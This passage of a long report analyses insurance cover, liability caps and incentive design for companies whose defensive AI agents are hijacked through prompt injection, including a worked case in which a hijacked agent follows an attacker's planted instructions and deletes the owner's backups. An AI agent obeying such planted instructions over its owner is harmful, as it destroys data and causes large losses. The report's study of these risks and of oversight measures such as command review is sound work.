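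The commentary in PropertyCasualty360 says that general liability forms never contemplated this exposure and that the endorsements clarify that intent. But it also says that adding an endorsement will generally reduce cover, because the forms did not specifically exclude AI before. A policyholder without the endorsement could therefore argue that its policy still provides the cover that the endorsement would have removed.

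ISO forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but neither RAND nor Joe Lam, who helped write the AI exclusion endorsements at Verisk, had figures on how many insurers have adopted them. Lam defends exclusions on the grounds that underwriters without them "might just walk away from the risk" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, expects some form of AI exclusion to spread quickly through most kinds of insurance, but thinks competition for customers could slow this down. McMullin knows of no leading court decision on how to read the exclusions' wording.

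### Berkley's exclusion and the vendor's insurance

Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, as quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. It also excludes claims about a company's AI policies, staff training and public statements. An executive accused of overstating what the company's AI could do, or of saying too little about it, would have no cover under a policy with this exclusion.

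The exclusion doesn't affect the manufacturer's claim under its cyber policy. It could matter if shareholders sued the directors for giving an agent so much access, because directors' and officers' insurance would normally pay for their defence.

Berkley's exclusion could matter more in the vendor's policy. Technology companies buy errors and omissions insurance to pay customers who lose money when a product or service fails. If the vendor's policy contained the exclusion, the insurer would have a strong case for refusing any claim about a hijacked agent. The vendor could probably pay $600,000 from its own funds, but if a court set aside the cap and awarded the manufacturer $24m, the vendor might have no insurer to help pay it. A buyer should therefore ask for the wording of the vendor's policy, because a certificate showing only the limit won't reveal the exclusion.

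### Exclusions for failing to maintain security

Some cyber policies exclude losses that occur because the customer failed to maintain certain security measures, often the ones it described when applying. These clauses don't mention AI, but they could weaken the manufacturer's claim more than an AI exclusion in another policy would.

The best-known dispute involved Cottage Health, a Californian hospital group. After Cottage left about 32,500 patients' records exposed online, its insurer, Columbia Casualty, funded a $4.125m settlement. The insurer sued in 2015 to get the money back, alleging that Cottage had not kept up the security practices described in its application. A federal court dismissed the case because the parties had skipped the mediation the policy required, so the court never ruled on the exclusion.

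An insurer can also try to cancel the policy from the start over a false answer. Travelers tried this in 2022 after a ransomware attack on International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had said it required a second check on logins, but Travelers alleged that the check protected only the firewall. They agreed to cancel the policy.

Applications often ask whether the company keeps backups offline or separate from its main network. Suppose the manufacturer answered yes and later gave its defensive agent permission to delete those backups. The insurer could argue that the answer was, or had become, untrue, and put the full $25m in doubt. The manufacturer would be safer if it updated its answers whenever it gave an agent new permissions.

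Chubb offers a milder version for customers that leave known software flaws unfixed. Customers have 45 days to fix a flaw after it is published, and then bear a growing share of any loss it causes. This suits ordinary software but not prompt injection, which has no patch for an owner to install.

### How 26 insurance products treat 55 AI threats

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market by comparing each of 55 threats from security catalogues with each of 26 insurance items, which gave 1,430 combinations. The items were 14 products or endorsements that cover AI, six older types of insurance such as cyber and crime, and six exclusions or expected exclusions.

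Three people independently coded each combination of product and threat, using insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and press reports. They coded it as affirmative (the product expressly covered the threat), silent (cover depended on disputed wording) or excluded. AI models helped them find sources and check consistency, but people made every decision. The coders discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious code if they couldn't agree.

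| Code | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | 67.8% | |

The 52.7% measures what insurers say in public. The matrix contains no data on paid claims, so the figure doesn't mean that insurers would pay for about half of AI losses. If an insurer's product page named a threat, the coders marked that threat as covered without seeing the policy. Leung and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on affirmative cover and say that stricter evidence would give a much lower figure. The count also gives a start-up's new product the same weight as standard cyber insurance, which far more companies buy.

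The threat closest to the worked case is "goal hijacking", in which an attacker redirects an agent's aims. The coders marked seven products as covering it: standard cyber insurance, a cyber endorsement from the insurer Coalition, and AI or autonomous-system policies from Armilla, AIUC, Testudo, Vouch and Apollo. They marked technology errors and omissions insurance as silent. Berkley's PC 51380 excludes it, as do exclusions aimed at architects and engineers. The coders gave standard cyber insurance, errors and omissions insurance and Berkley's exclusion the same codes for attacks on web-browsing agents as for goal hijacking.

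The coders marked Armilla, AIUC, Testudo and Munich Re's performance guarantee as affirmative for prompt injection, including instructions hidden in documents. They also marked cyber insurance as affirmative for goal hijacking. But Leung and colleagues' example of "silent" coverage is whether a prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System" under a cyber policy, which is the question in the manufacturer's dispute with its insurer. That example is hard to reconcile with the affirmative code for cyber insurance, so the code isn't good evidence that an owner's insurer would pay.

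The coders gave the ISO endorsements only three "excluded" codes because they counted just the threats that the wording directly captures. Leung and colleagues warn that a broad reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more threats.

No product was coded as either affirmatively covering or excluding the "lethal trifecta", which makes data theft by injection possible. Leung and colleagues think the first response should be to redesign the agent, since the danger depends on how its owner has configured it. Insurers could then ask about the configuration before offering cover. Leung and colleagues also expect cyber insurance to remain the main cover for prompt injection, with AI policies paying for losses that cyber wording doesn't naturally cover.

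### What the AI-specific policies offer

A policy written for AI can avoid the argument about unauthorised access by naming the agent's failure as the covered event. But most of these policies are liability insurance, which covers what a company owes to others but not its own lost production. The table combines Leung and colleagues' catalogue with RAND's findings as reported by Hinton.

| Product | What it covers | Limit or condition | Pays the owner's own loss? |
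|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI Liability | Claims from model errors and agent failures | Up to $25m since January 2026 | Not as liability cover |
| AIUC AI Liability | Claims from agent failures, including data leaks | Up to $50m, tied to an audit against AIUC's own standard | Not as liability cover |
| Munich Re aiSure | AI that performs below a guaranteed level | A separate limit for each guarantee | Possibly, through the vendor's guarantee |
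| HSB AI Liability | Small businesses' liability for AI | Sold to small businesses since March 2026 | Not as liability cover |
| Coalition's AI endorsement | Security failures involving AI, and fraudulent transfer instructions | Part of Coalition's cyber policy | Yes, to the extent that the cyber policy does |

Suppose the manufacturer had also bought $25m of AI liability cover, and that this policy paid the whole $8m owed to outsiders. The cyber policy's full $25m limit could then go towards the manufacturer's own losses. With the vendor's $600,000, the manufacturer would bear $6.4m instead of $14.4m, before counting the AI policy's retention. If the cyber insurer refused to pay, the manufacturer would still bear $31.4m. The two insurers might also argue over which should pay first, since many policies pay less when another policy covers the same claim.

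Coalition's endorsement is better suited to the largest part of the loss because it amends a cyber policy, which already pays for lost income and restoration. The endorsement covers computer security failures that involve AI. The manufacturer would want it to expressly include an agent following an attacker's planted instructions.

Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, insures a vendor's guarantee to its customers that its AI will reach a certain level of performance. If the vendor in the worked case had guaranteed to pay $5m, more than eight times the liability cap, whenever its agent obeyed an outsider, insurance money could reach the manufacturer through the vendor. It is unclear whether Munich Re would insure a guarantee against attackers, because most performance guarantees concern accuracy and Leung and colleagues saw only the company's public materials. RAND describes Munich Re's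 AI cover more broadly, as insuring both first-party and third-party losses.

There is little evidence of how these insurers handle claims. When Leung and colleagues wrote, Armilla and AIUC had offered this cover for less than two years, and no insurer in the study had published detailed loss figures. In a companion paper, most of the same researchers compared the matrix with 3,054 public AI incidents and found little relation between the two. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but the incident data contained no cases of it.

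### How one flaw changes the insurer's risk

Insurers exclude attacks by states partly because one attack can cause thousands of claims in a day. A flaw shared by many AI agents could do the same.

Suppose an insurer covers N companies, and each has a probability p of losing L in a year to a hijacked agent. The variance of one company's loss, which measures its spread around the average, is L²p(1−p). If the hijackings are independent, the variances add up, so the standard deviation of the insurer's total loss is L√(Np(1−p)). If a single flaw hits every company or none, the insurer loses NL with probability p, and the standard deviation is NL√(p(1−p)), which is √N times larger. The average loss is the same in both cases.

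The table uses 1,000 companies, each with a 1% probability of losing $25m, the limit of the manufacturer's cyber policy. It assumes the insurer collects the average loss in premiums and must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, the standard in EU insurance law.

| | Independent hijackings | One flaw hits all |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $250m | $250m |
| Standard deviation | $79m | $2.49bn |
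| Loss in a one-in-200 year | $475m (19 companies) | $25bn (all 1,000) |
| Capital needed beyond premiums | $225m | $24.75bn |
| Yearly cost of that capital per customer, at 10% | $22,500 | $2.475m |

If hijackings were independent, each customer would pay about $272,500 a year for $25m of cover. If one flaw could hit everyone, the fair price would be about $2.7m, over four times what the manufacturer pays for the agent. Few companies would buy the cover at that price. If the common flaw had a 0.4% chance of causing losses each year, an insurer could also pass a one-in-200 capital test without holding enough capital to survive those losses.

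Real attacks would probably fall between these extremes. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for such cases. With probability q, a shared failure raises the average loss per customer from a to b. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss approaches q(1−q)(b−a)² instead of zero.

Suppose a shared flaw appears once in 200 years and costs a fifth of an insurer's customers $25m each. In that year, the average loss per customer rises from $250,000 to $5m. Because of this risk, the standard deviation of the average loss can't fall below about $335,000, however many customers the insurer adds. If customers' losses were independent, it would be about $79,000 with 1,000 customers and would keep falling as more joined.

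Firms' losses are likely to be somewhat correlated. Trout and colleagues say three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. Instructions planted in a popular software library could reach thousands of agents, and the AI Now researchers' text worked unchanged on models from two companies. An insurer therefore can't rely on its customers' use of different vendors to prevent simultaneous losses.

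But owners with the same weakness won't necessarily suffer equal losses, because some will have kept backups out of the agent's reach and others will have given it permission only to report problems. Trout and colleagues add that developers patch quickly, and that attacks able to hit most agents at once had only been demonstrated by researchers and had caused no major loss. They also note that many applications keep a second provider's model ready in case the first fails. A spare model helps during an outage, but it can't restore backups that a hijacked agent has already deleted.

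A court ruling that a common type of liability cap is unenforceable could also cause many claims at once, because every vendor using similar terms would become a bigger risk to its insurer. Insurers also cannot count on recovering a large loss from the model provider. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market.

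### The CrowdStrike outage as a test

The July 2024 outage is the closest real example, because one faulty update stopped computers at many companies on the same day. Estimates of the cost come from companies that model risk or arrange insurance, and most date from the following weeks.

| Estimate by | Who bore the loss | Total loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | Fortune 500 companies, except Microsoft | $5.4bn | $0.54bn to $1.08bn |
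| CyberCube | Cyber insurers worldwide | Not estimated | $0.4bn to $1.5bn |
| Guy Carpenter | Cyber insurers worldwide | Not estimated | $0.3bn to $1bn |

Parametrix's estimate implies that these large companies bore $4.3bn to $4.9bn themselves, or 80% to 90% of the loss. Parametrix attributed this to high retentions and policy limits that were low relative to the losses. The manufacturer in the worked case bears only 36% if both its insurer and the vendor pay in full. Its retention is $1m, compared with the $50m that United had to absorb before its cover began.

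The outage cost insurers less than a mass hijacking might. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update within 78 minutes, many companies recovered before their waiting periods ended, and the update destroyed no backups. Even the highest estimate of insured loss is 6% of the $25bn in the example above. The outage shows that insurers can absorb a widespread failure lasting hours or days, but it gives little evidence of whether they could absorb one in which thousands of companies must rebuild their data.

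### Limits, pools and public backstops

An insurer's simplest remedy is to set a lower limit for events that hit many customers at once. Chubb, for instance, has sold cyber policies with separate limits for widespread events since 2021. If each of the 1,000 policies paid at most $5m for a shared flaw, the insurer's worst loss would fall from $25bn to $5bn. But the manufacturer's own share would rise from $14.4m to $34.4m just because the attacker had also hit other companies. The manufacturer couldn't know in advance which limit would apply, and might have to argue about whether its attack had the same cause as another company's.

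Trout and colleagues recommend going further and excluding losses from failures at model providers for now, because they don't consider that risk insurable yet. They acknowledge that the exclusion can't work without logs good enough to show what failed. In a hijacking, it would also reopen the engineers' dispute over whether the fault lies in the model or in how the vendor used it.

Companies could instead form a pool, or mutual, which collects their premiums and pays their losses. Leung and colleagues think this could work in sectors where companies use AI in similar ways, because members could set common security standards and buy extra insurance for extreme losses. But that similarity also makes one attack more likely to hit every member. A pool of 1,000 owners running the same agent would need as much capital as the insurer in the table. It would have to pass most of the risk to reinsurers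 or investors whose other risks, such as hurricanes, are unrelated.

Catastrophe bonds are one way to reach those investors, who would earn interest in normal years and lose their money if a defined event occurred. That event is hard to define. An outage at a model provider is easy to verify but may not match what insurers lose, since hijacked agents could delete their owners' backups while the provider's service ran normally. A bond that pays according to total insured losses would avoid this mismatch, but investors would have to trust insurers' claims data, and this market has very little of it.

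A government could cover losses above a certain level, as the United States does for terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which held up construction projects, and Congress created this programme the following year. Under the current rules, an insurer pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance. The government then pays 80% of losses above that, within a yearly limit of $100bn for the whole programme. An insurer with $1bn of such premiums and a $25bn loss would pay about $5.2bn, and the government about $19.8bn.

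The federal backstop can apply to cyber policies, but it would not cover a mass hijacking for profit. The Treasury must certify that the attackers were trying to coerce the population or influence the government, and it has never certified an event. Covering ordinary criminals' attacks on AI agents would require a new law. Leung and colleagues think such a law is unlikely soon because no AI event has yet forced lawmakers to act. They also consider a public backstop the remedy most likely to encourage carelessness, unless insurers and owners keep a substantial share of each loss.

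It is also unclear whether governments need to act at this scale. Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. The $25bn example would fall in that range if many insurers shared the loss. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect worries about insuring AI liability to prove exaggerated. They point out that cyber insurance also began with small amounts of cover and is now a $16.6bn business in the US. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, is less willing to wait and proposes four policy interventions to strengthen the US market.

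Cyber insurers learned to price ransomware and other crimes they once knew little about, which is encouraging for hijackings that hit one company at a time. The comparison with cyber insurance is weaker for a shared flaw that exposes many companies at once, because a single $25bn event would exceed the figure Abraham and Sharkey cite for yearly premiums across the entire US cyber market.

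## Which allocation gives vendor and owner reason to take care

Who pays after a hijacking also affects how likely a hijacking is. A vendor that expects to lose at most $600,000 has less reason to spend on a safer agent than one that could lose $40m. An owner that expects full compensation has less reason to restrict what its agent can delete. Economists developed their method for analysing these incentives mostly with cars and factories in mind, but it suits defensive agents well because both the vendor and the owner can prevent some of the loss.

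### Counting precautions as well as losses

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. Since precautions cost money, the best outcome usually includes some accidents. *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (Posner, 2005) criticises much of the book but calls this goal of minimising total cost a useful way to begin. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) recommends placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply.

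Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, analyses accidents that two parties can both help prevent. Applied to a hijacking, the aim is to minimise

x + y + p(x,y)L

where x is the vendor's yearly spending on care, y is the owner's, p(x,y) is the chance of a hijacking given both, and L is the loss. Shavell warns that looking for a single cheapest avoider can mislead here, because usually both parties ought to do something.

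The vendor controls how well the agent's model resists planted instructions, at least by choosing the model. It also sets the agent's default powers and releases patches. The owner controls the agent's permissions, its isolation from critical machines, and the backups. A backup that the agent can't reach lowers the expected loss by limiting the damage from a hijacking, though it doesn't make one less likely.

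Judge Learned Hand set out his formula for carelessness in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), and applied it to the owner of the damaged property. Two men working for other companies had carelessly adjusted a barge's mooring lines in New York harbour. The barge broke loose, hit a tanker and sank. The barge owner's attendant had been away for 21 hours without an excuse. If he had been on board, he could have called two nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept the barge afloat.

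The court let the owner recover all the damage from the collision, which the attendant couldn't have prevented, but only two-thirds of the damage from the sinking. A missing backup is much like the missing attendant, so a court that followed this approach would reduce the manufacturer's damages only for the part of the loss that a backup would have avoided.

### The worked case under three rules

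Suppose care costs the vendor $0.4m a year and the owner $0.3m. The invented probabilities below illustrate how much each party's care lowers the chance of a $40m loss.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of hijacking per year | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 4% | $1.6m | $1.6m |
| Vendor only | $0.4m | 2% | $0.8m | $1.2m |
| Owner only | $0.3m | 1.5% | $0.6m | $0.9m |
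| Both | $0.7m | 0.25% | $0.1m | $0.8m |

The cheapest result is for both to take care. Whether they do depends on how much of the loss each expects to bear.

With a $0.6m liability cap, care would save the vendor at most 2% of $0.6m, or $12,000 a year, so it won't spend $0.4m on care. The owner bears the other $39.4m of the loss. Care costs the owner $0.3m and saves it almost $1m, so only the owner takes care, and the total cost is $0.9m.

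Now suppose the vendor must pay the full $40m however careless the owner was. Care cuts the vendor's expected payments from $1.6m to $0.8m, so it spends the $0.4m that care costs. The owner bears none of the loss, so it takes no care. The total is $1.2m, which is higher than under the cap, and hijackings are also more common.

Something similar may have happened when American states made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Calabresi believed the change greatly reduced accidents. Posner finds it unclear whether the change made any systematic difference, and cites research suggesting it may have increased injuries by making workers less careful.

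A negligence rule with shared fault can give both parties a reason to take care. If the owner is careful, a careless vendor expects to pay 1.5% of $40m, or $0.6m a year, and can avoid this by spending $0.4m. If the vendor is careful, it owes nothing and the owner bears the loss, so the owner spends $0.3m to save $0.7m. Both take care, and the total cost is $0.8m.

However a court would divide the loss between two careless parties, at least one of them would do better by taking care. Shavell credits the economist Brown with the first clear proof, in 1973, that negligence rules can lead both sides to take the right amount of care. Making the vendor pay unless the owner was careless also gives both sides reason to take care, but the vendor then bears the remaining $0.1m of expected loss.

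A cap that applies to negligence claims removes this incentive, because a careless vendor would then expect to pay only $9,000 a year. The cap would have to be about $26.7m before the vendor had reason to spend $0.4m, so even a negotiated cap of five times the annual fee, or $3m, would be far too low. Lifting the cap only for gross negligence has a limited effect, because a few cheap tests may be enough for the vendor to avoid a finding of gross negligence.

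### When different figures change the answer

Having both parties take care has only a small advantage in this example, because once the owner is careful, the vendor's care prevents $0.5m of expected loss for $0.4m. It would be cheapest for the owner alone to take care if the vendor's care cost more than $0.5m, if the loss were below $32m, or if a hijacking remained more than 0.5% likely with both taking care. The cap would then produce the best result.

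Making the vendor pay for everything would work well, however, if the owner's care cost more than $0.7m a year, because it would then be cheapest for the vendor alone to take care. The cost of the owner's care includes any usefulness the defensive agent loses when the owner restricts it.

The number of customers may matter most. A model that is better at resisting planted instructions protects every customer, but the example compares the vendor's whole $0.4m with one owner's loss. If the same $0.4m protected 100 similar owners who were all careful themselves, it would prevent $50m of expected loss a year. Even with a $0.6m cap, the vendor would save $750,000 in expected payments if it paid the cap after every hijacking. That is more than the $0.4m, so it would take care.

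The cap can still do harm, because a cap equal to 1.5% of the loss leaves the vendor with only 1.5% of the financial reason to prevent it. If the improvement cost $1m instead, the vendor would refuse it, even though owners would lose an expected $50m a year as a result.

### Care that a court cannot see

Negligence gives the best result in the example only because the court can tell who was careful. Shavell points out that the rule encourages only the precautions that courts can assess. A court can check an agent's default settings or the date of a patch, but it would struggle to decide how much longer the vendor should have trained the model to resist attacks. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) gives research and development as an example of something that is hard to include in a negligence standard.

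Strict liability avoids this problem for the vendor, which pays whether or not anyone can identify its mistake. If the vendor can raise the owner's carelessness as a defence, however, the owner needs to take only the precautions a court can see. It might keep an offline backup but do little to monitor what the agent does each day.

The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on whose hidden precautions matter more. For prompt injection, the vendor's probably do, because the owner's most valuable precautions, setting permissions and keeping backups, leave records. This favours strict liability for the vendor, with a defence if the owner was careless, at least if the records survive the attack.

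Negligence also works less well if owners can't prove their claims. If a careful owner won only half of its cases against careless vendors, a careless vendor would expect to pay $0.3m a year, which is less than taking care would cost. In the example, owners have to win at least two cases in three to give the vendor a reason to take care. Courts could in theory make up for this by raising damages. Shavell shows that if an injurer pays only with probability q, multiplying the damages by 1/q restores the incentive. A vendor that escapes liability half the time would have to pay $80m for a $40m loss when it is held liable. A less drastic solution would be to keep better logs, so that owners could prove more of their claims.

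Uncertainty about what standard a court will apply to prompt injection can also make careful vendors spend too much on precautions, mainly to protect themselves in a lawsuit. Lawsuits are expensive too. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. If the vendor paid for every hijacking of a careful owner, the average of $0.1m a year in compensation would cost at least another $0.1m to deliver. That would bring the total to $0.9m, no better than under the cap. A negligence rule should lead to fewer claims, but each would probably cost more because the parties would argue about fault.

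### Why price could make the legal rule irrelevant

The vendor and owner already have a contract and can bargain over care as well as price, but the analysis so far assumes that they simply respond to the rule.

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) discusses a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and eat the crops. If the two can bargain without cost, they will reach the arrangement that produces the most value whether or not the rancher is liable, and the law decides who has to pay whom.

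The vendor and owner could do the same. Under the cap, the vendor's care would save the owner about $0.49m a year, so the owner could offer $0.45m for it and both would gain. If the vendor had to pay for the whole loss, the owner's care would save the vendor $0.7m. Restricting the agent's permissions and keeping offline backups costs an owner $0.3m, so the vendor could offer a $0.5m discount to owners that do both.

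Economists have applied the same reasoning to product prices, notably in *Liability rules and income distribution in product liability* (Hamada, 1976). An informed buyer looks at the full price, which includes the losses it will bear. Suppose the vendor can supply a basic agent for $0.6m a year, and the owner itself takes care.

| | Careless vendor, owner bears the loss | Careful vendor, owner bears the loss | Careful vendor, vendor bears the loss |
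|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's fee | $0.6m | $1.0m | $1.1m |
| Owner's care | $0.3m | $0.3m | $0.3m |
| Owner's expected loss | $0.6m | $0.1m | $0 |
| Full price | $1.5m | $1.4m | $1.4m |

The owner chooses the careful vendor even though its fee is $0.4m higher. Making that vendor liable adds $0.1m to the fee and removes $0.1m from the owner's expected loss, so the full price stays the same. A careless vendor would lose its customers under either rule. Apart from the fixed $0.6m, the full price is x + y + p(x,y)L, so a buyer that minimises it also achieves the aim of accident law.

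This is the best economic defence of liability caps. But Calabresi and Melamed stress that it requires perfect knowledge as well as free negotiation, and buyers of defensive agents have far from perfect knowledge.

### Where the price argument fails

If owners can't tell careful vendors from careless ones, they won't pay $0.4m more for care, so no vendor has reason to provide it. Public tests, such as the comparison of Claude Code and Codex that Anthropic commissioned, help, but a test of known attacks doesn't measure the yearly chance that a new one will succeed in a particular factory.

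A vendor could try to prove that it takes care by offering to pay more after a hijacking. In the example, a promise to pay $10m would cost a careful vendor $25,000 a year and a careless one $150,000. The $125,000 difference is much smaller than the $0.4m cost of care, so a careless vendor could profitably make the same promise. It would lose money on the promise only if the amount exceeded $32m.

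Owners may also misjudge the risk. Shavell thinks commercial customers often judge risks fairly well because they buy repeatedly and in large quantities, but this reasoning is weaker for a new product whose worst failures are rare. Under the cap, an owner that puts the chance of hijacking at less than about 30% of its true level will stop taking care. The vendor doesn't take care either, and the total rises to $1.6m.

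An owner can also be wrong about the contract. The chief executive in the Secureagentics newsletter who expected compensation from the model provider in effect had the incentives of someone fully protected. If the provider knew that its cap applied, neither side would have much reason to take care. When the vendor really is liable, its fee includes the true risk, so the buyer doesn't have to estimate it.

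When vendor and owner bargain, they also ignore harm to outsiders for which nobody has to pay. The owner takes account of the $8m it owes to outsiders, but suppose each hijacking also caused $10m of unpaid harm. The vendor's care would then be worth $0.625m a year to everyone together but $0.5m to the two companies. If that care cost $0.55m a year, even perfectly informed companies would rationally do without it.

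In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) reach a similar result in a model of agents that act in users' accounts on other companies' platforms. The agent's provider gains only part of the benefit of making the agent safer, so it spends too little on safety. Zhang and Xu propose guaranteeing access only to agents that meet verifiable requirements, such as audit records and permissions that users can revoke. They don't model security agents inside a company's own network, but owners could set similar conditions before giving an agent control of production systems.

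Companies may also run too many agents. If careful companies owe outsiders nothing for the extra $10m, their cost of running an agent excludes $25,000 of expected harm a year, a small amount compared with a $600,000 fee. The omission would matter more if agents stayed dangerous despite every reasonable precaution, as the AI Now Institute believes they do. Shavell finds strict liability most useful for such activities because it makes them more expensive and so discourages them.

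Finally, liability gives a vendor little reason to take care if the vendor is too small to pay. If the vendor has only $5m, its liability is in practice capped at $5m even when a court sets aside the agreed cap. Carelessness would then cost the vendor at most $75,000 a year. Shavell lists several remedies, including minimum asset requirements, safety regulation, and liability for a party with some control over the one that can't pay. The model provider may have far more money, but making it liable would help only if it could influence how the vendor builds the agent.

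If owners can't see how much care a vendor takes, or underestimate the risk, those are reasons to make the vendor pay more of the loss. But any liability rule is less effective if the vendor can't afford to pay. When it's unclear who can prevent a loss most cheaply, Calabresi and Melamed would place the cost on whoever can most easily persuade the right party to act. That is probably the vendor, which can offer a discount for safe settings or build them into the product. An owner that wants a more robust model may have to persuade a company it has no contract with.

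### How insurance changes the incentives

Insurance reduces the buyer's financial incentive to take care, which economists call moral hazard. In the worked case, the manufacturer bears $14.4m of a $40m loss after its cyber policy and the vendor have paid. If the vendor is careless, the manufacturer's own care reduces the chance of a hijacking by 2.5 percentage points and saves it an expected $360,000 a year, slightly more than the $300,000 that care costs. If the policy limit were $30m instead of $25m, the saving would be only $235,000, and the manufacturer would save money by no longer taking care.

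Insurance can even undo the good result under negligence. If the vendor is careful and owes nothing, a hijacking leaves the manufacturer with $15m of uninsured loss. Taking care then reduces the manufacturer's expected loss by only $262,500, so it stops taking care, and the chance of a hijacking rises from 0.25% to 2%.

Premiums can restore the incentive if the insurer can see whether the customer is careful. If the vendor is careless, the $25m policy costs the insurer an average of $1m a year if the owner is careless too, and $375,000 if the owner is careful. If the premium reflects the difference, the owner saves $625,000 by taking care, on top of the $360,000, and has as much reason to take care as it would without insurance. The same applies to a vendor's liability insurance. But if the insurer can't observe care, Shavell expects it to leave customers with part of the risk and expects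 them to take less care than they should.

Security conditions, such as a promise to keep backups offline, are a blunter incentive. The threat of losing $25m is a strong reason to comply, provided the owner understands the condition and remembers it when changing the agent's permissions.

An insurer could also intervene before a loss. Xu and colleagues point out that a timely review can prevent a loss that an accurate premium would only move from one company to another. They would require a review whenever it is expected to save more in claims than it costs. They tested such controls on records of 1,000 real coding tasks by AI agents, and the average of the worst 5% of losses fell by 72%. That result is encouraging, but the losses were estimated, not taken from insurance claims.

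Their rule can justify even unreliable reviews. Suppose an agent asks to delete every backup, and there is one chance in 1,000 that an attacker has hijacked it. Restoring the data would cost $8m, so the expected loss is $8,000. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would reduce that expected loss by about $1,090, so a $100 review would be worthwhile.

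### Whether cyber insurers improve security

Some evidence from other fields suggests that insurance can encourage care instead of weakening it. Posner reports research finding that negligence law reduces accidents, including car accidents, partly through its effect on liability insurance premiums. But car insurers have millions of claims to learn from and can easily check a driver's record.

*Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky and colleagues, RAND, 2019) examined policies that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Many insurers charged a flat rate, and only the more sophisticated ones adjusted the price for a customer's security practices. An owner with a flat-rate policy gets no discount for restricting its agent. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), written for the British defence institute RUSI, found that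 insurance had done less to improve companies' security than policymakers had hoped.

After heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021, many insurers began to require a second login check and protected backups, which gave companies a direct reason to adopt them. It is hard to tell how many attacks this prevented, because criminals' methods and police action changed during the same period. Insurers can also learn which precautions work. The broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' security questionnaires with their claims in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) and found that automatically enforcing secure settings had the strongest link to fewer incidents. Companies that do this may also be more careful in other ways, so the link doesn't prove that the settings prevented attacks.

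Cyber insurance therefore seems able to spread a few easily verified precautions, but it has a weaker record of pricing each customer's risk. For defensive agents, this suggests that insurers could do most good by checking permissions and backups. They are much less able to judge how well a model resists planted instructions, and the owner's insurer has no contract with the vendor that would let it demand improvements. If the cap also limits what that insurer can recover from the vendor after a hijacking, neither the owner's premium nor the insurer's claim gives the vendor much reason to build a safer agent.

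## Proposals to make software makers liable

Laws that shift more of the loss to vendors could give them a stronger reason to build safer agents. The proposals differ mainly in whether a careful vendor would still have to pay and whether a business could claim compensation. The debate over software liability is decades old, according to *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 123 articles. None of the American proposals below is known to have become law by early December 2026.

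### A duty of care with a safe harbour

In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed a law that would make software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions. They would owe this duty to "consumers, businesses, or critical infrastructure providers" (quoted in Computing's *US announces far-reaching 5-point cybersecurity strategy*), so a business like the manufacturer could have made a claim under such a law.

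The law firm Pillsbury reports that the planned law would have stopped vendors from using contracts to shift liability to users, and would have exempted open-source developers from liability when their components are used in commercial products. The strategy's wording on contracts was narrower and would have barred only companies with market power from "fully disclaiming" liability. A vendor could argue that a $600,000 cap is not a full disclaimer.

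The strategy paired this duty with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it follows set practices. The reason was that even the most advanced security programmes can't prevent every flaw, according to ProgramBusiness' *Biden National Cyber Strategy Seeks to Hold Software Firms Liable*. That is especially true of prompt injection. But the strategy left the practices to be defined later, Congress never passed the law, and the administration left office in January 2025.

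Jim Dempsey of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center tried to define the missing standard in *Standards for Software Liability* (2024), which proposes a minimum standard for the product and a safe harbour based on how the vendor developed it. Regulators would base the minimum on a list of flaws that attackers commonly exploit, according to Livesay (2024), in *Stanford's Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards*. A vendor whose product contained a listed flaw would be liable. The safe harbour would protect vendors from liability for flaws that are harder to find, if they had followed secure development practices.

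The minimum could cover flaws like the one exploited in the 2023 attacks on MOVEit, a file-transfer program made by Progress Software. The attackers used SQL injection, in which a program passes hostile text to a database as a command. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent this. Dark Reading's *Software Security* reports that Progress had so far avoided liability for its customers' losses and meant to collect the full $15m of its cyber insurance.

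Prompt injection is similar, but nobody has a complete fix for it. A minimum standard that prohibited the flaw would ban every agent built on a language model. A workable standard would have to regulate the design around the model. For example, it could bar an agent from deleting backups without approval from a separate system that never reads untrusted text.

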